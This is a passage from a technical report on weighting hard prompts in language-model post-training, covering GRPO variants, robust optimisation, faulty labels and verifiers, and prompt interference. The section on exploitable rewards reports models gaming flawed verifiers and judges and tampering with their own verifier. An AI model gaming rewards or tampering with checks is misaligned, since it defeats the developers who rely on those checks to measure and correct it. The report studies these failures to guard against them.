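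The second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes the number of responses per prompt in each bin instead of the weights, keeping the average at four. A prompt gets about 2 to 12 responses, depending on its bin. This is meant to reduce noise. If the variance of a bin's update is $v_b/n_b$ with $n_b$ responses per prompt, noise is lowest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$.

Both methods improved on GRPO. The table shows average pass@8 in per cent after training on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

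| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In a smaller test, Prompt-GDRO also raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of MATH problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. These gains support moving effort towards prompts that the model sometimes solves. Neither method gave the most weight to the prompts with the lowest success rates, so the gains are not evidence for doing that.

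Rollout-GDRO took responses away from bin 0, which the study defines as the prompts with the lowest pass@8, although one caption in the study describes the bin as solved tasks. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.01, cutting the number of responses from four to two lowers the chance of getting a correct one from 3.9% to 2.0%, while raising it to 12 would increase the chance to 11%. An allocation that minimises noise across the whole batch can therefore make the model less likely to learn anything from the prompts it handles worst.

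## Low-scoring prompts that should not get more weight

A prompt can have a low measured success rate for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Of the five causes below, only a missing skill justifies extra weight.

| Cause of the low score | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | A stronger model or an expert gives an answer that passes | Add weight |
| The reference answer or label is wrong | Strong models agree on an answer that differs from the reference | Correct or remove it |
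| The verifier rejects good answers | A person accepts responses that the program rejected | Fix the verifier and measure again |
| The prompt is ambiguous | Careful people give different, defensible answers | Rewrite it or accept several answers |
| No model could do it | Information is missing, or every model fails | Leave it out and retest later |

These signs can be wrong. If a stronger model also fails, the reference answer may be wrong, or the problem may just be very hard. In reinforcement learning, prompts the model never solves also provide almost no training signal, which is one reason to reduce the focus on hard prompts over time, as FADE does.

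### How common the errors are

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Reference answers are often wrong too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined 600 training items that ask for a database query, and 372 (62%) had to be corrected.

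These errors are especially common among low-scoring prompts. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 mathematics responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Most of the false rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation. Early in a training run on hard problems, the checker rejected all eight responses to 50% of prompts, but when language models re-marked the responses, only 35% of prompts had no correct response. So about 30% of the prompts that looked unsolved had at least one correct response.

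Judges that work without a reference answer have a similar weakness. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that how well they recognise correct responses depends on the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite its figures for one judge, which rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

False rejections don't always attract extra weight, however. Suppose a verifier rejects a random fraction $f$ of the correct responses to a prompt and accepts no wrong ones. The measured success rate is then $(1-f)p$, and a small gain in the true rate has the weight

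$$(1-f)\,h'\big((1-f)p\big).$$

If a fraction $f$ of correct responses is wrongly rejected, Atkinson's curves give a prompt with true success rate $p$ an effective weight of $(1-f)^{1-\varepsilon}p^{-\varepsilon}$. At $f=0.49$, the prompt gets about half its proper weight under the plain average ($\varepsilon=0$), exactly its proper weight under the logarithm ($\varepsilon=1$), and about twice its proper weight at $\varepsilon=2$. With the logarithm, the higher priority weight cancels the loss of reward. The false rejections still waste samples, since at a true success rate of 0.10 they raise the chance that all eight responses fail from 43% to 66%. In supervised fine-tuning nothing cancels the error, so a weight equal to the inverse of the measured success rate would be about twice what it should be.

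### What 5% of wrong reference answers can do

Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts. The model succeeds 90% of the time on 800 of them and 30% of the time on 150 harder ones. The remaining 50 have wrong reference answers, which the model's responses match 2% of the time. The table shows how different rules would divide the total priority weight.

| Rule | 50 wrong references | 150 hard prompts | 800 easy prompts |
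|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Square root | 24% | 19% | 57% |
| Exponential, $\kappa=2.75$ | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| Logarithm | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Worst twentieth (CVaR) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The logarithm gives the errors about five times as much weight as the hard prompts. The exponential, whose weights are bounded, still gives the hard prompts more weight than the errors.

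If a prompt's reference answer is wrong, a higher score means the model gives that wrong answer more often, so extra weight on the prompt does harm. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the wrong answer on every visit to the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model must first produce the wrong answer by chance, which happens on about 28% of visits when it samples 16 responses per visit.

Some prompts with wrong reference answers score high. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own wrong answers as references. It earned 149% more reward during training than with correct references, but afterward scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A developer who inspects only low-scoring prompts would miss these errors, though a prioritarian rule would give those prompts little weight.

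### Discarding the highest losses

One remedy is to discard the prompts with the most extreme losses before reweighting the rest. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed why this might help. The researchers trained small networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. Two kinds of DRO did worse than unweighted training, and their results fluctuated from one pass over the data to the next. After the researchers removed 1,000 high-loss examples out of 5,049, both methods became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected unweighted training but made both DRO methods much worse.

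During training, DORO sorts the examples in each batch by loss, drops the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest loss, and applies DRO to the rest. Zhai and colleagues tested it on hair colour in photographs and on toxicity in online comments, with 16 overlapping groups in each dataset.

| Method | Photographs, worst group | Comments, worst group | Comments, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 53.9% | 64.6% | 92.0% |
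| CVaR | 66.4% | 63.9% | 89.1% |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% | 68.0% | 90.5% |
| Chi-square | 67.8% | 65.6% | 90.1% |
| Chi-square with DORO | 68.3% | 67.2% | 90.1% |

The gains for the chi-square version are within the margin of error. The researchers also used group labels to choose the best model from each run, which a developer without labels could not do.

DORO assumes that errors have the highest losses and that $\epsilon$ is at least the true error rate. In the example with 1,000 prompts, discarding the worst 5% removes every wrong reference and leaves only hard prompts in the worst tenth of the remainder. If only 2% are discarded, errors still make up 31% of that tenth, while discarding 10% removes a third of the hard prompts along with the errors. The batch also has to be large enough, because DORO rounds the number of discarded examples down. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and a batch of 64,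 it discards nothing. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean.

A prioritarian would also object that if the prompts with the highest losses come from speakers of a neglected dialect, discarding those prompts excludes the people the weights were meant to help. The developer should check which groups the discarded prompts come from.

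### Comparing the loss with what is achievable

A reference model can help separate hard prompts from faulty ones. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) ranks each example by its excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus that of a small reference model trained on separate data. A mislabelled example might have a loss of 3.0 under the current model and 2.9 under the reference model, so its excess loss is 0.1. A hard but learnable example might have losses of 2.0 and 0.8, for an excess of 1.2, and one the current model has already learned might have losses of 0.2 and 0.1, for an excess of 0.1. The hard but learnable example therefore ranks well above the other two.

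In controlled tests, the great majority of the examples with the highest plain loss were mislabelled. Excess loss instead measures how far the model's loss exceeds a reference model's. On a million clothing images with unreliable labels from the web, selecting examples by excess loss matched the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps and ended 2 percentage points higher. This worked even though the reference model was only 62% accurate.

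In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to whole sources of pretraining text, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. They train a small reference model, then use group DRO to train a second small model on the excess loss of each source. They use the average group weights from that second run to set the data mix for a much larger model. On a collection of 22 sources, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix predicted text better in every source, and its average accuracy on five tasks rose by 6.5 points. Favouring the sources with the highest plain loss, rather than the highest excess loss, gave smaller gains.

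Xie and colleagues also found that a 1-billion-parameter model trained directly with the changing weights did worse than an unweighted one on all 22 sources. A fresh model of the same size, trained on data resampled in the new proportions, beat the unweighted one on 19. This suggests using the adversary to choose a data mix and then training normally on it, though they did not test this for fine-tuning. They warn that with very small groups, DRO can put all its weight on a few of the worst examples.

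Like regret, excess loss measures room to improve rather than poor performance, so a language that the reference model also handles badly gets little weight. The method can also give extra weight to examples with a consistent labelling error, because a reference model trained on data with the same error will reproduce it and so have low loss on them. When answers can be checked, a developer could instead use a stronger model's success rate minus the current model's. A prompt with rates of 0.80 and 0.05 is a good candidate for extra weight.

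Minimax regret makes a similar correction for whole mixes of data. A model's regret on a mix is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model could reach on that mix, and training minimises the largest regret across mixes. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with two sources of numbers. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its prediction for both sources, and the loss is the squared error.

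| Prediction | Loss, constant source | Loss, random source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks 0.6. This reduces the loss by 0.03 on the random source, where most of the loss is unavoidable, but does much worse on the constant source. Minimax regret picks 0.3.

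Agarwal and Zhang also give a case that favours DRO. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 on two sources, and another has 0.51 and 0.40. If the lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.40, minimax regret chooses the first model, even though its loss is only 0.01 lower on the first source and 0.50 higher on the second. Minimax regret suits a developer who thinks the high losses are mostly noise, but it needs an estimate of the best achievable loss on every mix of sources.

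### Capping weights and checking prompts by hand

Capping the weights limits how much weight errors can get, without requiring anyone to identify them. If the weights average 1 and none exceeds $B$, then errors that make up a fraction $\eta$ of the prompts get at most $B\eta$ of the total weight. With 5% errors and a cap of 3, they get at most 15%. In the example with 1,000 prompts, holding the logarithm's weights constant for success rates below 0.1 cuts the errors' share from 64% to 26%.

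Agarwal and Zhang's analysis gives another reason for a cap. Their error bound has a term proportional to $B/\sqrt n$, where $B$ is the largest allowed weight and $n$ is the number of training examples, so doubling $B$ requires four times as much data to keep that term the same. However, a cap also limits the weight on prompts that deserve it.

Checking the worst prompts by hand is the most reliable remedy. In the example, a developer who read the worst 100 prompts would find all 50 wrong references. For a large dataset, the developer can check a random sample of the lowest-scoring tenth. If 100 sampled prompts contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If 30 are faulty, the developer should repair the data before adding weight. The developer should check the model's rejected responses as well as the references, because the verifier may reject a correct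 response even when the reference is right.

Zhu and Kang found that training on their corrected database queries instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. In a separate test with half the mathematics references wrong, changing the algorithm didn't fully make up for the errors. Five alternatives to GRPO, including one given the true error rate, all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

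### Preference pairs with high loss

In preference tuning, some robust methods raise the weight on high-loss pairs and others lower it. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of distributionally robust DPO, whose adversary puts more weight on high-loss pairs. Mandal and colleagues designed their version to handle changes in the mix of prompts, but a pair's loss depends on its label as well as its prompt.

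Noise-robust methods treat a high loss as a sign that the label may be wrong. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reduces the influence of unreliable pairs. R3M, described in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026), assumes that a few labels are corrupt and fits the reward model so that they have less effect. FocalPO also gives less weight to badly misranked pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that robustness should target the labels, because developers can control which prompts and responses they collect, but more data won't remove the uncertainty in human preferences.

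Suppose that partway through DPO training, 95% of pairs have a margin of 3 and the other 5% have a margin of −3. Let $\ell$ be a pair's DPO loss. A simple noise-robust rule multiplies each pair's gradient by $e^{-\ell}$, while KLDPO with $\tau=1$ does the opposite and multiplies it by $e^{\ell}$.

| Rule | Total weight on a pair | Share on the misranked 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-robust | $\sigma(-m)\,\sigma(m)$ | 5% |
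| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 51% |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | $e^{-m}$ | 96% |

If the 5% are labelling mistakes, KLDPO trains the model almost entirely on the wrong preferences. If they are correct labels for a kind of request the model handles badly, the model needs extra training on them, which the noise-robust rule doesn't provide. The losses are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to choose between the rules.

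To find out why pairs have high loss, the developer can draw a few hundred of them, hide the original labels, and have several people judge each pair again. If the judges mostly confirm the original labels, the model lacks the skill and extra weight is reasonable. If they mostly reverse them, the labels are wrong. If the judges disagree with each other, the two responses may be about equally good, or groups may want different answers. The developer should then check whether the disagreement follows language, country or some other group before dismissing it as noise.

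The right amount of extra weight also depends on the share of reversed labels. A wrong label pushes the model in the opposite direction from a right one, so if a fraction $e$ of equally strong pairs are wrong, the net push is $1-2e$ times that of clean data. With 30% of pairs wrong, the net push is 0.4 times as strong, and above 50% the pairs do more harm than good. A developer can relabel pairs from several ranges of loss and add weight only where errors are rare.

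### Rewards that the model can exploit

A flawed verifier or reward model can also accept bad responses, which is most dangerous on hard prompts. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 2% of wrong ones. On a prompt with a true success rate of 0.90, 99.8% of accepted responses are correct. At a true rate of 0.01, the verifier accepts about 3% of responses, and about two-thirds of those are wrong. Training reinforces them anyway, and the logarithm makes a gain in acceptance rate on this prompt count about 30 times as much as the same gain on the easier one.

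According to Gupta and Joshi, these accepted errors mostly slow learning if they are random. They are much more dangerous if they share a feature the model can learn to reproduce. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and the success rate on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. In another, a model trained against a language-model judge learned to start 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. Gupta and Joshi also report that models able to tamper with their own verifier return to tampering most readily when legitimate reward is scarce, as it is on hard prompts.

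Reward models that give graded scores carry the same risk. A low score on a prompt may mean that the responses are poor, or that the reward model scores responses to this kind of prompt inaccurately. In either case, extra weight increases the pressure on the language model to raise its score, and exploiting an error in the reward model may be easier than learning the skill.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Their remedy is to separately check whether some responses are correct and use the results to correct the update. This works only if the correction is stronger than the verifier's push towards errors, so steeper weights on hard prompts may require a stronger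 correction.

The most useful responses to check are those the verifier has recently begun to accept on prompts that used to fail. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical training run with a weak judge in which the share of newly credited rubric criteria that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, they found no such trend.

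## What other prompts lose, and when weighting changes nothing

Once a developer has removed the faulty prompts, the extra weight goes to prompts the model could learn. Whether the model then does worse on other prompts depends on whether it can do well on all the prompts at once.

### When every transform has the same optimum

Davis and Recht point out that if a model is expressive enough to solve every training prompt, the choice of transform doesn't affect which model is best. The transform $h$ is increasing, so $h(p)$ is never above $h(1)$, and its average over prompts reaches $h(1)$ only if $p=1$ on every prompt. A model that always answers correctly therefore maximises the plain average, the average logarithm and the average of any other increasing transform. With a single prompt, maximising any of these transforms is the same as maximising $p$, because anything that raises $p$ also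 raises $h(p)$.

On this argument, weights change how training proceeds but not its final result, so easy prompts lose nothing in the long run. Davis and Recht add that the transform may still affect the course of training, and that its practical effect is hard to predict when there are many prompts. Image and text classifiers can be used to test the argument, since they often fit all their training data.

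### Weights that fade in classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the networks with different weights agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Taking majority votes over nine runs removed some randomness from the first figure, but the weights clearly made little difference.

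A short calculation shows why. If a classifier gets an example right by a large margin $m$, its logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)},$$

which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by $\log w$. For a weight of 256, the difference is 5.5. That is a lot when margins are around 5 and almost nothing when they are around 500. A network that can separate its training data keeps lowering the loss by enlarging every margin, so the weights matter less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of this effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, limits the margins, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' influence. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the margins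 and had no such effect.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. Suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at zero, and one training example with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every update adds some multiple of (1, 2) to the parameters, so training can reach only one perfect fit, (1, 2), whatever the example's weight. The same reasoning applies to many examples if the model has more parameters than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks if every example's weight settles at a positive value. They also show that a penalty on the parameters changes the outcome only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

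Sagawa and colleagues saw this in their hair-colour test. With standard settings, group DRO and unweighted training both fitted almost every training photograph, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group of test photographs. Group DRO had a large advantage only with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. With early stopping, its accuracy on the worst group was 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for unweighted training, but its average accuracy was 91.8% rather than 94.6%. Weighting can still help when a model fits the training data perfectly. Both methods did so on photographs of birds, yet group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group and unweighted training scored 60.0%.

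Larger models can make the problem worse. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted groups by the inverse of their size and trained models of different sizes. When classifying hair colour, the smallest model got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while the largest models got more than 60% wrong, even though their average error was lower. The large models memorised the rare examples instead of learning a rule that covered them. Discarding examples from the common groups worked much better than weighting. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. Drawing a rare example more often is equivalent to weighting it, so the effect should fade in the same way. Discarding an example, however, changes what the model has to fit.

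Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a case between these extremes, in which developers retrain only the last layer of a network on a small fresh dataset. Let $\pi$ be the rarer class's share of the data and $\delta$ the number of parameters per example. The usual weight on the rarer class is the ratio of the class sizes, $r=(1-\pi)/\pi$. They show that equal error rates in the two classes require a weight of

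$$r+(r-1)\,\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4. The formula gives 7 at $\delta=0.2$ (one parameter for every five examples) and 25 at $\delta=0.35$. The weight therefore has to become larger as the model comes closer to fitting every example, and from $\delta=0.4$ upwards, no weight equalises the errors. The formula assumes squared loss and normally distributed data. In tests on photographs, it correctly predicted that smaller datasets need larger weights, but it didn't always give the best value.

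Fine-tuning usually stops well before the effect of weighting fades. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, which normally takes three or four passes through the data. With the most extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that the model labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to settle. Weighting should therefore affect an ordinary supervised run, but may do little when a developer trains on a small dataset until the model has memorised it.

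### Why language models rarely reach the shared optimum

The simplest reason other prompts get worse is that the model has limited capacity. Suppose that every 0.01 gained on a hard prompt means losing 0.02 on an easy prompt, so that the best attainable models satisfy $p_{\text{easy}}=1-2p_{\text{hard}}$.

| Objective | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
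| Square root | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Logarithm | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Here each transform chooses a different model, and no amount of further training brings them together.

Two objectives that share an optimum can also give different results, because training may stop long before reaching it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows this with an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The classifier improved steadily with cross-entropy, which maximises the average logarithm of the success rate, and MaxRL came close to matching it when given enough samples per image. REINFORCE, which maximises the plain average, made almost no progress. A model that guesses among 1,000 categories has a success rate of about 0.001, so the gradient of the plain average is about a thousandth the size of the logarithm's.

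Many reinforcement learning runs also penalise the model for moving away from the reference model it started from. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, then even with unlimited capacity each prompt settles where

$$h'(p)=\beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right],$$

with $p_0$ as the reference model's success rate. At $\beta=0.5$, a prompt that starts at 0.05 settles at 0.28 under the plain average and at 0.60 under the logarithm. A prompt that starts at 0.95 ends at 0.99 under both. In this case extra weight helps the hard prompt at no cost to the easy one. The penalty also gives the scale of $h$ a meaning it otherwise lacks, because doubling $h$ now has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

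Finally, if two groups want different answers to the same prompt and the input doesn't identify which group is asking, no model can satisfy both. The transform then determines how the loss is divided between the groups.

### Prompt interference

Prompts can also conflict during training when a perfect model exists. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure this conflict by the inner product of two prompts' gradients:

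$$\kappa(x,x')=\langle\nabla p(x),\nabla p(x')\rangle.$$

A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of prompt $x$ changes the success rate on $x'$ by about $\eta\,\kappa(x,x')$. If $\kappa(x,x')$ is negative, a step that raises the success rate on $x$ lowers it on $x'$.

To find when weighting lowers the average success rate $J$, let $a(x)=\langle\nabla p(x),\nabla J\rangle$. This is the average of $\kappa(x,x')$ over all prompts $x'$, including $x$ itself, and it measures how much a step on $x$ improves the average. With priority weights $w(x)=h'(p(x))$, the update is $\mathbb{E}[w(x)\nabla p(x)]$, and a small step along it changes the average by $\eta$ times

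$$\mathbb{E}[w(x)\,a(x)]=\mathbb{E}[w]\,\|\nabla J\|^2+\operatorname{cov}(w,a).$$

The equality holds because the mean of $a$ is $\|\nabla J\|^2$. With equal weights, the covariance is zero, so a small enough step can't lower the average. With unequal weights, the average falls if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the other term. For this to happen, the heavily weighted prompts must tend to be the ones whose improvement makes the others worse. Barakat and colleagues derive the condition for pass@k, but the same derivation works for any weights.

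In an example with one easy and one hard prompt, the squared length of the gradient is 4 for the easy prompt and 1 for the hard one, and the inner product of the two gradients is −1.5. Then $a$ is 1.25 for the easy prompt and −0.25 for the hard one, so the average falls if the hard prompt has more than five times the weight of the easy one. With success rates of 0.05 on the hard prompt and 0.95 on the easy one, the ratio of the hard prompt's weight to the easy one's is 1 under GRPO, 4.4 under the square root and 19 under the logarithm, so only the logarithm lowers the average. If the inner product were −0.5 instead, both values of $a$ would be positive and no weights could lower the average.

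Barakat and colleagues give an example with two prompts that a very simple model represents almost identically but that need opposite answers. The model starts with success rates of about 0.86 on the easy prompt and 0.10 on the hard one. One large training step on pass@10 raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46. Pass@1 falls even though both metrics have the same optimum, where the model solves both prompts by relying entirely on the one feature that distinguishes them.

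### What pass@8 training cost

Barakat and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8. Each of the five runs used 2,000 mathematics problems, and they tested the model on 500 others, sampling 32 responses to each. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients of pass@1 and pass@8, which is negative when the two gradients conflict.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
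|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

After training, a user who tried each of the 500 test problems eight times would solve about eight more of them, but a user who tried each problem once would solve about 12 fewer. Both changes are well outside the margin of error, and the gradients came into conflict as pass@1 fell, as the theory predicts. However, without a matching run on the plain average, it isn't clear how much of the fall came from the prompt weights and how much from further training of a model already tuned for mathematics. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of task.

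In a separate test, the researchers measured gradients for prompts that two larger reasoning models almost always or almost never solved. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the set had 464 easy prompts and 86 hard ones. Improving the hard prompts tended to lower the average, and weighting by pass@k was enough to reverse the direction of the update. Leaving out prompts of middling difficulty probably exaggerates the conflict, since pass@k gives some of them non-negligible weight.

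Interference can also occur between prompts the model usually solves, not just between easy and hard ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 5.6% of prompt pairs interfered negatively for a small coding model, and the five strongest cases all involved prompts with success rates of at least 69%. Some of this may be noise, because in two of those five pairs the model had solved both prompts on every try, and a success rate of 1 has no gradient.

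### Why MaxRL did not show the same loss

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports pass@1 as good as GRPO's or better, along with higher pass@k, although MaxRL also favours hard prompts. One possible explanation is that MaxRL never neglects easy ones. With $T$ terms of its series, its weight is

$$1+(1-p)+\dots+(1-p)^{T-1},$$

which is never below 1, the weight under the plain average. MaxRL's update is the plain average's update plus extra terms for harder prompts. The pass@8 weight drops below 1 at a success rate of about 0.26.

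The absolute floor can't be the whole explanation, because only the ratios between weights affect the direction of the update. With 16 responses per prompt, MaxRL gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 about ten times the weight of one with a success rate of 0.95. In the two-prompt example, a ratio above five lowers the average, so MaxRL would lower it too. MaxRL's advantage is that the ratio can't exceed the number of responses, while pass@8 gives the prompt at 0.05 about 900 million times the weight of the one at 0.95.

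A weight that falls to zero on easy prompts does not always reduce pass@1. The $1-p$ and pass@8 weights both fall to zero as $p$ approaches 1, but in the programming tests by Decugis and colleagues, the 7B model's pass@1 was higher with $1-p$ than with the plain average, and lower with pass@8. The important difference between the two weights may be at intermediate values of $p$, where the pass@8 weight has already fallen much further.

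The studies also use different baselines. Barakat and colleagues compare a tuned model before and after further training, while most of MaxRL's gains are relative to GRPO. In the largest MaxRL experiment, the models hadn't yet had any post-training, so they had more room to improve on every kind of prompt. A fairer test would start from one model and train it separately with the plain average, MaxRL, pass@8, and pass@8 with a floor on its weights.

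### A trade that the objectives judge differently

Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers it on an easy one from 0.95 to 0.90. The sum of the success rates falls by 0.03, so the plain average falls too. Under GRPO's idealised transform, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, the hard prompt gains 0.084 and the easy one loses 0.192, so the sum falls by more, 0.108. Under the logarithm, the hard prompt gains 0.336 and the easy one loses 0.054, so the sum rises by 0.282. The last column of the table shows how far the success rate on the easy prompt could fall, given the same gain on the hard one, before each objective would decrease.

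| Objective | Verdict on the update | Lowest acceptable rate on the easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Rejects | 0.93 |
| GRPO, idealised | Rejects | 0.93 |
| Square root | Accepts | 0.87 |
| MaxRL, 16 responses | Accepts | 0.78 |
| Exponential, $\kappa=2.75$ | Accepts | 0.77 |
| Logarithm | Accepts | 0.68 |
| Pass@8 | Accepts | 0.25 |

The update improves even the square-root objective, whose weights are fairly mild. Whether that is desirable depends on the users. If people send each prompt 100 times, they get two more right answers to the hard one and five fewer to the easy one. For someone who relies on the easy answers without checking them, the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Pass@8 allows far larger losses because, at a success rate of 0.25, a user who can check eight answers still finds a right one 90% of the time.

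### Limiting the losses

Barakat and colleagues suggest three remedies but have not tested them: capping the weights, reducing the weight of prompts that interfere with the average, and removing the part of an update that would lower pass@1.

A cap or a floor works by limiting the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. Let $A_+$ be the total of $a(x)$ over prompts where it is positive, and $A_-$ the total size of $a(x)$ where it is negative. If all weights lie between $L$ and $U$, a small step can't lower the average as long as

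$$\frac UL\le\frac{A_+}{A_-}.$$

In the two-prompt example, the limit is 1.25/0.25, or 5. A developer who can't estimate $a(x)$ can still add a constant to every weight, which is the same as mixing the plain average into the objective. Adding 1 to the pass@8 weights cuts the ratio between the weights of prompts with success rates of 0.05 and 0.95 from about 900 million to 6.6.

Reducing the weight of interfering prompts is harder to justify when the weights exist for moral reasons. A prompt has a negative $a(x)$ when improving it hurts the prompts that dominate the average, so reducing its weight could, like discarding the highest losses, take priority away from the people the weighting was meant to help.

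Removing only the conflicting part of the update preserves more of the priority. Let $g$ be the weighted gradient. If $\langle g,\nabla J\rangle$ is negative, the developer replaces $g$ with

$$g-\frac{\langle g,\nabla J\rangle}{\|\nabla J\|^2}\,\nabla J,$$

which is at right angles to $\nabla J$, so a small step leaves the average roughly unchanged. This may cost very little. At the final cosine of −0.25 in the pass@8 experiment, the corrected step would keep about 94% of the immediate gain in pass@8. The calculation assumes accurate gradients and plain gradient steps, whereas real runs have noisy gradients and usually use optimisers that rescale each parameter's update.

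The correction protects the average but not individual prompts, so gains on middling prompts could offset a large loss on easy ones. A developer who has promised reliable performance on some task can use the gradient of that task's success rate in place of $\nabla J$. If the aim is to help people the model serves badly, a small fall in the average may be acceptable, and the limit should instead apply to the groups that a loss would hurt most.

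## Applying the weights to safety and honesty failures

A wrong answer to a math problem usually harms only the person who asked, and one wrong answer is about as bad as another. But a harmful response can injure people who never used the model, and a single one can be worse than thousands of others. A model can also fail by inventing an answer or by refusing a harmless request.

### Frequency, severity and who bears the harm

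A success rate measures only how often responses are acceptable. Suppose a model answers one prompt with a mild insult 20% of the time and another with dangerous medical advice 1% of the time. Suppose also that the insult counts as 1 unit of harm and the advice as 100.

| Prompt | Success rate | Weight under the logarithm | Average harm | Average harm, worst tenth of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
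| Insult | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Medical advice | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.0 | 10 |

The logarithm gives more weight to the insult prompt, although the other one does five times as much harm on average.

To weight by severity, a developer needs graded labels. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes a set of 1,250 prompts and responses in which annotators graded each prompt and each response separately on a four-level scale. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the model's reasoning and of its final response from 0 to 1, and these scores become weights in the DPO loss. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests decisions where harm conflicts with an operational goal, found that models already avoided harm more often when people had rated it as severe, though many still did badly in those cases.

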